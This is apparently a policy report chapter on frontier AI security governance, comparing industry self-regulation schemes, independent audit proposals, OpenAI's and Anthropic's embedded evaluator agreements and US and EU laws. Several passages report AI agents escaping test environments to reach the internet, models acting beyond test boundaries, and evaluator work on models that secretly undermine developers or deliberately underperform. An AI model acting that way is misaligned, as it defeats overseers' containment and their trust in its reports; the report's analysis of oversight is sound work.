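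### Nuclear operators and their regulator

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams of specialists, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each nuclear plant every couple of years. It grades the plants and tells the companies' chief executives how their plants compare, but does not publish the grades. The operators' shared insurer requires INPO membership and charges less for well-run plants.

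Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. King and Lenox discuss a 1994 book on INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who considered the scheme highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because there was no group of American reactors outside the scheme to compare with, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

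Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could not close a plant, but the NRC could. INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers' advice therefore risked losing its right to run the reactor. The arrangement combined reactor operators' knowledge with a public body's power to shut plants down.

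The nuclear industry's self-regulation through INPO was not foolproof. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The damage had built up over years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

### RAND's comparison of security regimes

Evidence from one industry may not apply to others. Mitch and colleagues tried to draw broader lessons by comparing American security regimes across sectors. They count seven cases, although their overview lists eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, cloud services used by the government, and two sets of rules for government contractors.

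The researchers chose the cases for variety. The sample includes regimes for protecting buildings and data, both compulsory and optional, with leaders that include government agencies and industry groups. All apply mainly to private organisations in the United States. This is a sensible way to collect ideas, but every regime they chose already enforced a security standard. The sample has no industry that relied on promises alone throughout, and it includes neither Responsible Care nor INPO. The researchers also found too little public data on actual security to say which kind of regime protects best, so their findings are mainly about compliance, which is easier to observe.

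They concluded that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, independent checks and some means of enforcement, and that compliance suffers when any of these is weak. The evidence is strongest for independent checks. American health regulators at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own data security. When the regulators began to audit a sample, they found widespread violations. The Defense Department also let its contractors assess their own security until a 2019 audit found that many lacked basic protection such as multifactor authentication. The department then decided to require outside assessments of many contractors. Organisations can therefore exaggerate their compliance, or misunderstand what the rules require, even when those rules are legally binding.

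After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the electricity industry set up a council to write voluntary reliability standards. The council could not enforce them, and some companies did not fully follow them. A weak company could endanger its neighbours' supply, so careful companies had a reason to want rules for everyone, and the council itself asked for legal powers. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout, and let the industry group continue writing them.

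Government regimes also had failures. The number of investigators for health data fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. Officials had not updated their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, according to a 2020 review, and the legal authority for that programme lapsed in 2023. Industry groups can sometimes keep standards more current, but a federal review found that the electricity industry's own standards left out some recommended cybersecurity practices.

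Regulators in these cases seldom used their harshest penalties. They usually gave organisations time to fix problems and reserved punishment for serious or repeated violations. This suggests that binding rules need not lead to constant fines, although small companies still complained about the cost of compliance.

### Which schemes changed behaviour

The schemes with the best results relied on more than promises, but the cases differ too much to prove that any one feature causes success. King warns in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that "we don't know enough about how self-regulation is sustained".

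| Scheme | What outsiders could see | Who could punish a member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British device code | Whether a company had a reporting policy | Nobody until 2024 | Slow uptake, then a law |
| Privacy seals | The badge and the written policy | The certifier, which rarely did | TRUSTe's members were worse than average |
| Payment cards | Certificates, and thefts that became public | Card networks, through the banks | Wide adoption, patchy compliance |
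| Responsible Care | Toxic emissions, because the law required reports | The trade association, which never expelled anyone | No faster fall in pollution, but fewer accidents |
| INPO | Grades for peers and the insurer, not the public | The insurer and the NRC | Large improvement, cause uncertain |
| Electricity standards before 2005 | Blackouts | Nobody | Incomplete compliance, then a law |

Five conditions help explain these differences: visible performance, a small membership, a shared reputation, the power to punish members, and a credible threat of legislation. The frontier AI industry meets some of these conditions better than the chemical industry did.

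### Performance that someone can see

Companies have little reason to improve what nobody measures. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because chemical companies had to report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. With privacy, outsiders could see only companies' written policies, and companies mostly improved those.

Frontier AI is currently closer to the privacy case. Outsiders can count safety frameworks but cannot measure how hard it would be to steal a model. If the law required companies to report containment failures, using a common definition, researchers would have something like the toxic emissions data. They could then compare companies, or check whether failures became rarer after a company made a promise.

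The analogy with pollution is weaker for the theft of model weights, because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, while a theft may stay hidden. The public would therefore learn more from an inspection of a company's defences than from a count of incidents.

INPO solved a similar problem by showing its grades to peers but not to the public. Electricity companies could open their plants to one another because most served separate areas and did not compete for customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's systems, however, might see research worth billions of dollars, so AI companies would probably need inspectors who work for no competitor.

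### Few members with a shared reputation

Voluntary schemes are easier to sustain in a small group, partly because each member keeps more of the benefit. Suppose a disaster at any company would cost the industry $10bn in lost business, and a $500m joint safety programme would prevent it. A company with a fifth of the industry's sales would save $2bn, so it would pay for the whole programme alone if necessary. If 160 companies of equal size shared the loss, each would save only $62.5m and would prefer that someone else paid.

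The numbers are invented, but the reasoning fits Responsible Care, which large and well-known companies were the most likely to join. It also favours self-regulation in frontier AI, where six companies signed the White House Accord of September 2026. But even the company in this example would count only the industry's loss and ignore the disaster's harm to everyone else.

A small group also has to include the companies that matter. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, and Chinese developers are outside it. INPO covered every American nuclear operator, and none of them could take a competitor's customers by running a reactor less carefully, whereas an AI company that spends less on security may gain a lead on its rivals. A small membership therefore helps less in AI than it did in nuclear power.

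The companies also need a reason to care about one another's failures. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes arose in industries that the public saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. Chemical companies and nuclear operators both knew that one accident could turn people against their whole industry.

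It is unclear whether the public would blame the whole AI industry for one company's failure. OpenAI has complained that California singled it out over a problem common to every major lab. Companies have more reason to act together if they share the blame. If people blame only the company that fails, its competitors may even gain from its embarrassment and will have little reason to help or pressure it.

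But companies could respond by protecting their reputation and neglecting the danger. King and Lenox stress that chemical companies organised to repair public opinion, which pollution affected only indirectly. A fishing village, by contrast, limits its catch because its members go hungry if the fish disappear. Joint statements can also act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike. Signing the Accord could have this effect if the public never learns which signatories did the work.

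### Penalties and the threat of law

*Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already pointed to Responsible Care's collective-action problems, which arise when each company gains by leaving the effort to the others. King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" should impose the penalties. A trade association is badly placed to do this because its members may go easy on friends or use the rules against rivals, and competition law limits how far companies may punish one another.

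The companies that rent out computing power and make advanced chips are the closest counterparts to the card networks in frontier AI. Few developers could train a leading model without them, so they could make good security a condition of service. But Google and Microsoft build competing models, and Amazon and Nvidia sell to the developers and invest in them. A chip maker that enforces a security rule may lose a large customer, whereas a card network has a financial reason to enforce its rules because it loses money when a shop's poor security leads to theft. An insurer would have a more direct interest in safety, though it would struggle to price the risk.

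Penalties also have to come before a breach if its harm cannot be undone. After a card theft, banks can cancel the cards and refund the customers, so penalising the shop afterwards is soon enough to teach other shops to be careful. A company cannot cancel stolen model weights, so an AI scheme would need to penalise weak protection before anyone exploited it, as the NRC can when it closes an unsafe plant that has not had an accident.

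The threat of a law can supply some of the pressure that a voluntary scheme lacks. More websites posted privacy statements while the FTC was deciding whether to ask for legislation, and nuclear plants took INPO's advice seriously because the NRC could act on it. But companies under threat may do only the minimum needed to satisfy lawmakers. Websites added the privacy statements that surveys counted, but many did little else to protect privacy. British device makers were slow to act even after ministers warned them that legislation would follow.

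AI companies face a real but vague threat of government intervention. California has sued OpenAI, and the US government took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 at 90 minutes' notice. But no legislature has told companies what security results they must achieve, or by what date, to avoid a stricter law. A specific demand would be harder to satisfy with a new document.

Lawmakers also tend to carry out such threats slowly. Britain's rules took effect five and a half years after the voluntary code, and enforceable standards for the American electricity industry took four decades. During those years, a manufacturer could correct its next product, and engineers could restore power after a blackout. But if someone steals the weights of a dangerous model during a trial of self-regulation, a law passed afterward can protect only later models.

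## Independent auditors as outside oversight

Independent auditors can start checking a company's security without waiting for a new law. These private experts examine and test a developer's confidential systems and records, then tell outsiders whether the company's claims are true. The company is no longer the only judge of its own security, and the state does not have to choose each security measure.

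*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out a detailed plan for independent audits of AI companies. Lead author Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he learned at OpenAI that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that the companies "kind of write their own rules".

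Brundage and his co-authors prefer private auditors because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the industry's speed. They also worry that auditing would give governments too much power over AI, since governments will already regulate it and use it for national security. But they think a purely private system would fail too, so they want governments to set minimum standards for auditors' competence and independence, and to punish negligent or misleading audits.

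### How an audit would work

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover information security (including the theft of model weights), misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems (such as a model escaping a test), and social harms (such as emotional dependence on chatbots).

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. A developer might protect its public service well but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed. An audit of ChatGPT could have been entirely accurate and still missed the unreleased prototype and the package service involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

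The auditors would need access to models, training records, governance documents and staff. They would also check how the company uses its computing hardware, since unexplained use could reveal an undisclosed training run. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its premises, or have an AI system summarise documents the company cannot hand over.

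The auditors would choose their own tests. They might repeat some of the company's evaluations to see whether it ran them as described, attack its safeguards, and ask staff whether daily practice matches written policy. They would also check that the model they tested is the one the company uses, and look for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming.

Before the auditors publish their report, the company could correct factual errors in it and fix any security flaws they found, but it should not influence the conclusions. The full report would go to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to a regulator. The public would get a summary or redacted version stating what the auditors examined, what they concluded and how confident they were.

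Each finding would expire when the conditions behind it changed. If auditors approved a test environment because it had no route to the internet, and engineers connected it to a package service a week later, the approval would lapse. Automated systems would monitor for such changes. A major release or serious incident would trigger a new review, and auditors would periodically review matters that change more slowly, such as governance.

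### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The levels do not measure how secure a company is, so auditors working at a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that its security is terrible.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | Deception by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some confidential information about it | Unlikely to detect it |
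| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some model internals, logs, past incidents, and staff from several departments | Still unlikely to detect it |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, and any area that worries the auditors | Can address the possibility |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance in full | Designed to detect active attempts |

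They recommend that all frontier developers start with AAL-1 and that the most advanced ones aim for AAL-2 in the near term. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and agreeing on methods.

The top two levels are not yet feasible, partly because auditors would have to establish that a company was not hiding anything. A developer could show them every record of one training run and conceal another. To rule this out, auditors would need a trustworthy account of what all the developer's computing hardware had done, including cryptographic evidence of where the records came from. They would also need full access to model internals, which few evaluators have had. That access would create a security risk, because attackers could bribe or impersonate auditors as well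 as employees.

AAL-3 audits also face organisational obstacles, since each would need a lead auditor for several years and many specialist subcontractors, and the profession is still very young. Brundage and his co-authors want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to pay for research and early trials. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable enough to support a treaty between rival countries, which would have to trust the audit results even though they don't trust each other.

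The audits available now are much better at catching honest mistakes than lies. An AAL-2 auditor visiting OpenAI in June 2026 might have asked about past incidents and learned that agents had reached the internet in May. But the auditor would have depended on staff to recognise those escapes as important and report them.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, including that they give the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

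On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which test AI models, and with Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for signatories to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year.

| Evaluator | What it studies | What it may see | A main limit |
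|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
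| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

OpenAI also intends to have METR assess its monitoring systems. As OpenAI has described them, none of the four evaluators' assignments covers protecting model weights from theft, so even if all four publish excellent reports, the public may learn nothing about whether a state could steal OpenAI's best model.

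*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. OpenAI decides whether to grant their requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls its own report, although OpenAI can read it first and request redactions of confidential information. The complete version will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

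The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a large gap, because the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was internal-only. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public or anyone the model might harm.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a further rule that if OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said in an interview, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, even if they couldn't tell what it was.

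Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the agreements but concluded that they did not meet Altman's promise. Transluce likewise wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators appeared to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

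OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Some restrictions are reasonable for a first attempt, and a company that has just had serious security failures should be careful about giving outsiders broad access to its network. But an evaluator who can ask only about known concerns is less likely to find the ones nobody has thought of. For example, Slack messages might have shown how OpenAI's staff discussed the warnings in May and June.

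### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the first step towards fulfilling Amodei's pledge. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will lead a team of Accenture evaluators in testing models and safeguards. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will be able to watch training, follow decisions about how it builds and releases models, speak directly to employees and report incidents.

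This is broader than the access OpenAI has described, but Anthropic announced it before settling many of the details, including how evaluators should report their findings. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the agreement is not exclusive. Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture will work for other developers.

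Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that it is awkward to pay for an arrangement while saying there should be a better one.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason not to upset that client. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. There are only a few large frontier AI companies, so an auditor that lost Anthropic or OpenAI as a client might have trouble replacing the work.

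The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on evaluators' independence. They said evaluators should not belong to frontier developers, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. A fixed fee would satisfy the last condition, but the auditor could still hope that a favorable report would lead to another contract.

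Refusing payment helps auditors stay independent, but doubts remain. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, yet David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Transluce is also working unpaid, but OpenAI is covering its computing costs. Both organisations need a developer's permission to do this kind of work, so even without payment they have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

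So far, that need has not prevented METR from publishing criticism. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use, and METR objected to its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic kept working with METR, which published reviews of two sections of the company's August report in October and November. This is good evidence that a frank evaluator can be invited back, but it comes from one company that had chosen to seek criticism.

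### Who chooses the auditor and controls publication

A company that chooses its own auditor can pick one known for lenient reports. The four organisations OpenAI chose have credible records, and Mowshowitz called them good picks. But OpenAI negotiated different terms with each, which makes their findings harder to compare, and each Transluce employee needs its approval to take part. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to check for spies, but it could use the same power to reject a persistent critic.

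Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to this power over staff and interviews. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the article's tone warrants some caution, but much of its case is based on terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published themselves.

Auditors have gained somewhat more control over what they publish. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. Readers could not tell whether METR had softened anything to get that approval. Under the November agreements, Apollo and Transluce can say when restrictions affected their conclusions.

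Confidential material also limits what readers can check. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by AI models, METR saw an unredacted internal review and asked the company to confirm several important assumptions, but it could not publish the answers. Brundage and his co-authors count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, so even a good example at that level required readers to trust the auditor about evidence they could not see.

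An opinion column in Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold from the public version of an audit report. The auditor would keep control of the technical conclusions, and the report would record the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. A company could then keep an unfixed flaw secret without also being able to hide an embarrassing result.

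### Small teams and large companies

AVERI had raised $7.5m when it launched and was aiming for $13m to support 14 staff, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluation averages about $200m a year, roughly 15 times AVERI's target. AVERI promotes audits and does not need a large testing operation, but the comparison shows how easily one developer's money could dominate the new auditing profession.

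Auditors also have little time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

A small audit team can miss a serious problem even if the company cooperates fully. If a developer runs 400 test environments and eight have an unintended route to the internet, an auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 66% chance of missing all eight. Checking 100 reduces that to about 10%. These figures assume the auditor chooses the sample. If company staff instead pick the environments they know best, the chance of missing the faulty ones could be much higher.

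More outside testing can create security problems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond a test's intended boundaries. Auditors therefore also need good containment, particularly when the developer has removed a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the dismissed OpenAI employees who wrote to its Safety and Security Committee, warned that former colleagues were now afraid to work with outside experts. Two of the three linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators.

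A developer can have good reason to dismiss an employee who shares secrets without permission, since a careless conversation could reveal an unfixed flaw or valuable research. It may also dismiss an employee for reasons unrelated to their having spoken to evaluators. OpenAI says it has a process that lets evaluators request interviews and obtain official statements about what they learn informally, so it does not forbid all contact between employees and evaluators.

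The three former employees knew firsthand how their colleagues reacted, but they could not know everything OpenAI's managers had considered. Outsiders cannot determine the reason for the dismissals from the two sides' positions alone. The effect on evaluators could be serious either way, because employees who merely suspect retaliation may stay quiet. An agreement that protected staff who spoke honestly to an approved evaluator, but still punished leaks to anyone else, would reduce that fear while preserving confidentiality.

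### An overseer for auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An auditor that ignored a serious flaw to please one developer would then risk losing all its auditing work.

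They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that people wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods, but an outside overseer could apply the same rules to every developer.

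Pooled funding would more directly address auditors' financial dependence on the developers they audit. Each developer could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the auditors and pay them from it. An auditor would then not lose income for writing a harsh report, provided the developers could not cut their contributions in response. Auditors would also need guaranteed access, because the developer would still control the building, the computers and the staff.

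Customers and insurers could put some pressure on AI companies to take part in audits. Brundage expects large businesses to ask for audits before they rely on a model, and thinks insurers could require them for coverage. But these businesses would mainly want to know whether the model was safe for them to use, and might care less about a test environment that endangered other people's computers.

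An overseer would not guarantee good audits. Brundage and his co-authors acknowledge that conflicts of interest and box-ticking have persisted in financial auditing since the post-Enron reforms. They also warn that voluntary audits could put careful developers at a disadvantage, because they would bear the cost while the most careless developers stayed out.

### Checking a claim, accepting a risk and stopping a test

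Auditors are best at checking factual claims. If a developer says that only 50 people can reach its model weights, an auditor can check this by examining the access records and trying to get in through other accounts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments largely as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them.

To judge whether 50 is few enough, an auditor can compare the number with a standard and estimate how likely a theft would be, but someone has to decide how much risk the public should bear. If the auditor uses the company's own policy as the standard, a company can pass by promising very little. If the auditor sets the limit, the decision is still made by a private firm that the public did not choose.

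An auditor also can't necessarily stop a company that fails an audit. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the safeguards of its model GPT-5.5, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked the serious attacks they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with considerable expertise, could not properly test that final version. The safeguards may have worked well, but OpenAI released the model even though the institute could not confirm this.

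The published terms of OpenAI's agreement with Transluce do not give Transluce the power to stop any of OpenAI's work. If Transluce's evaluators found an unsafe test in progress, they could take their concerns to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require changes, but neither the evaluators nor the owners of the computers at risk could make it act.

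## Government security rules and the objections to them

A government can give an outside body the power to make a company stop, which OpenAI's evaluators lack. It can also set one limit on risk for every developer in its market, including those that would never sign a voluntary accord. The case for doing so depends on whether officials could write and enforce good rules and would use their power for the public's benefit.

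### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to improve AI security in the United States. Under the strictest, Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards. The paper's illustrative scheme sorts models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as a rough guide to what they can do. Above 10²⁶ operations, a developer would submit a security plan, undergo regular audits and let government hackers test its systems for weaknesses. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶, it would adopt a standard set of measures and be audited once a year. Below 10²³, it would register its models and certify its own compliance with basic rules. A company that failed an audit would normally get a deadline for repairs, such as 30 days for a critical failure, before the regulator could fine it or suspend its training.

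Approval for federal use would rely on the government's buying power instead. Agencies would use models only from developers that had passed an outside security assessment, with stricter tests for more sensitive work. A developer that disliked the terms could stop selling to agencies. Under industry certification, developers would form a consortium, agree on common standards and have outside auditors check compliance. Joining would be voluntary, but a member that broke the rules could publicly lose its certificate.

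The last option is self-regulation with state help. Companies would make their own rules, and government agencies would share intelligence about attackers, carry out trial attacks and help vet staff. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, describes a bill of this kind. It would direct the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones, to write an "AI security playbook".

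| Option | Level of security | Likely compliance | Success at limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | Low |
| Approval for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with state help | Low | Low | High |

The researchers based these judgements partly on interviews with 17 people in early 2025, few of them current employees of AI companies. None of the four options exists yet for AI in the form they describe. The ratings also change within the report. In the summary, the researchers rate industry certification as highly successful at limiting burdens, but in a later chapter they call its burden moderate.

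The mandatory scheme is rated "High" for security, above the scheme for federal suppliers, largely because it would cover every developer of a high-risk model, including those that sell nothing to the government. Its toughest standards aim for roughly SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale, so it would not necessarily stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The scheme for federal suppliers would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle secret intelligence.

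### Laws and orders already adopted

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest security duty now in force. Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 115* extends this protection, where appropriate, to the model's whole life.

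The Act does not define "adequate". Until European technical standards are ready, companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then decides whether its model meets them and whether to go ahead. The company therefore makes the first judgement about how much risk the public should bear, but the European Commission can challenge that judgement. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, and can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

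California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the company. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased model weights, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state. But theft of weights or loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would not have counted on that ground. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older, more general laws.

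New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties to publish a framework and report incidents. A federal bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside the California and New York laws as a closely related statute on frontier safety. The California and New York laws let each company choose its level of acceptable risk, and neither gives officials a special power to halt a dangerous model.

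The federal government has relied on cooperation. According to the government technology publication MeriTalk, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework that lets developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using the framework to require a licence or advance clearance. A developer can decline the examination or ignore its results.

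### Three American proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create federal duties that increase with a developer's size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each model it releases and tell the government about critical safety incidents. These include any unauthorised access to model weights and any loss of control, even if nobody gets hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. Developers that had also spent at least $1bn on AI over three years and earned more than $50m would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether they followed it.

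The largest developers, with at least $10bn in AI spending and more than $5bn in revenue over three years, would also need a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so the bill goes beyond checking companies against their own promises. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it.

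That test could permit a lot of risk. Suppose a model offers $20bn in benefits and, as in the earlier example of an unsafe test, has a 2% chance of causing $50bn in damage. The model passes easily, even if the company refuses to buy the $150m test environment that would halve the danger. It would fail only if the chance of that damage rose above 40%. Like the Gordon–Loeb calculation, the test also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could correct part of this by setting strict minimum requirements for the companies' frameworks.

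The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would put the NSA in charge of the review. As MeriTalk describes the bill, developers would have to give the agency access to powerful models before their release and again after major changes. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

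This would give the government a say before customers could use a model, but the review would come too late to prevent some security failures. Someone could steal the weights during training, or the model could escape during an internal test. The review would not have covered the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report from 16 October, describes harm thresholds that match those in the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to test their models, disclose the findings and have independent evaluators assess them. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute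 for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act followed a 269-page draft that also covered jobs and research, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the narrower bill went to two House committees on 23 July. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but a Republican president makes the outcome uncertain. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and supporters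 will have to reintroduce them.

### Who decides under each rule

| Rule and status | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who picks the measures | Who checks | Who can stop the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The company, within a legal duty of "adequate" protection | The company, with a code of practice as a guide | The European Commission | The Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal and fine a company that refuses |
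| California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The company | The company | State officials, using published frameworks and incident reports | Nobody under these laws |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 (voluntary) | The company | The company | Federal agencies, if the company agrees | Nobody under the order |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Congress in general terms, and licensed verifiers in each case | The company, above a federal minimum | Auditors and licensed verifiers | The Secretary of Commerce |
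| American AI Security Act (bill) | Mainly the NSA | The company, following the NSA's recommendations | The NSA | The government, before release and within its deadline |
| Anthropic's draft (not yet introduced in October) | The company, unless the danger is imminent and catastrophic | The company | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge |

Under the rules already adopted, companies still make most of the decisions. Only the EU gives a public body a clear way to reject a company's view of acceptable risk. The American bills would move more of that decision outside the company, but they differ widely on who would make it.

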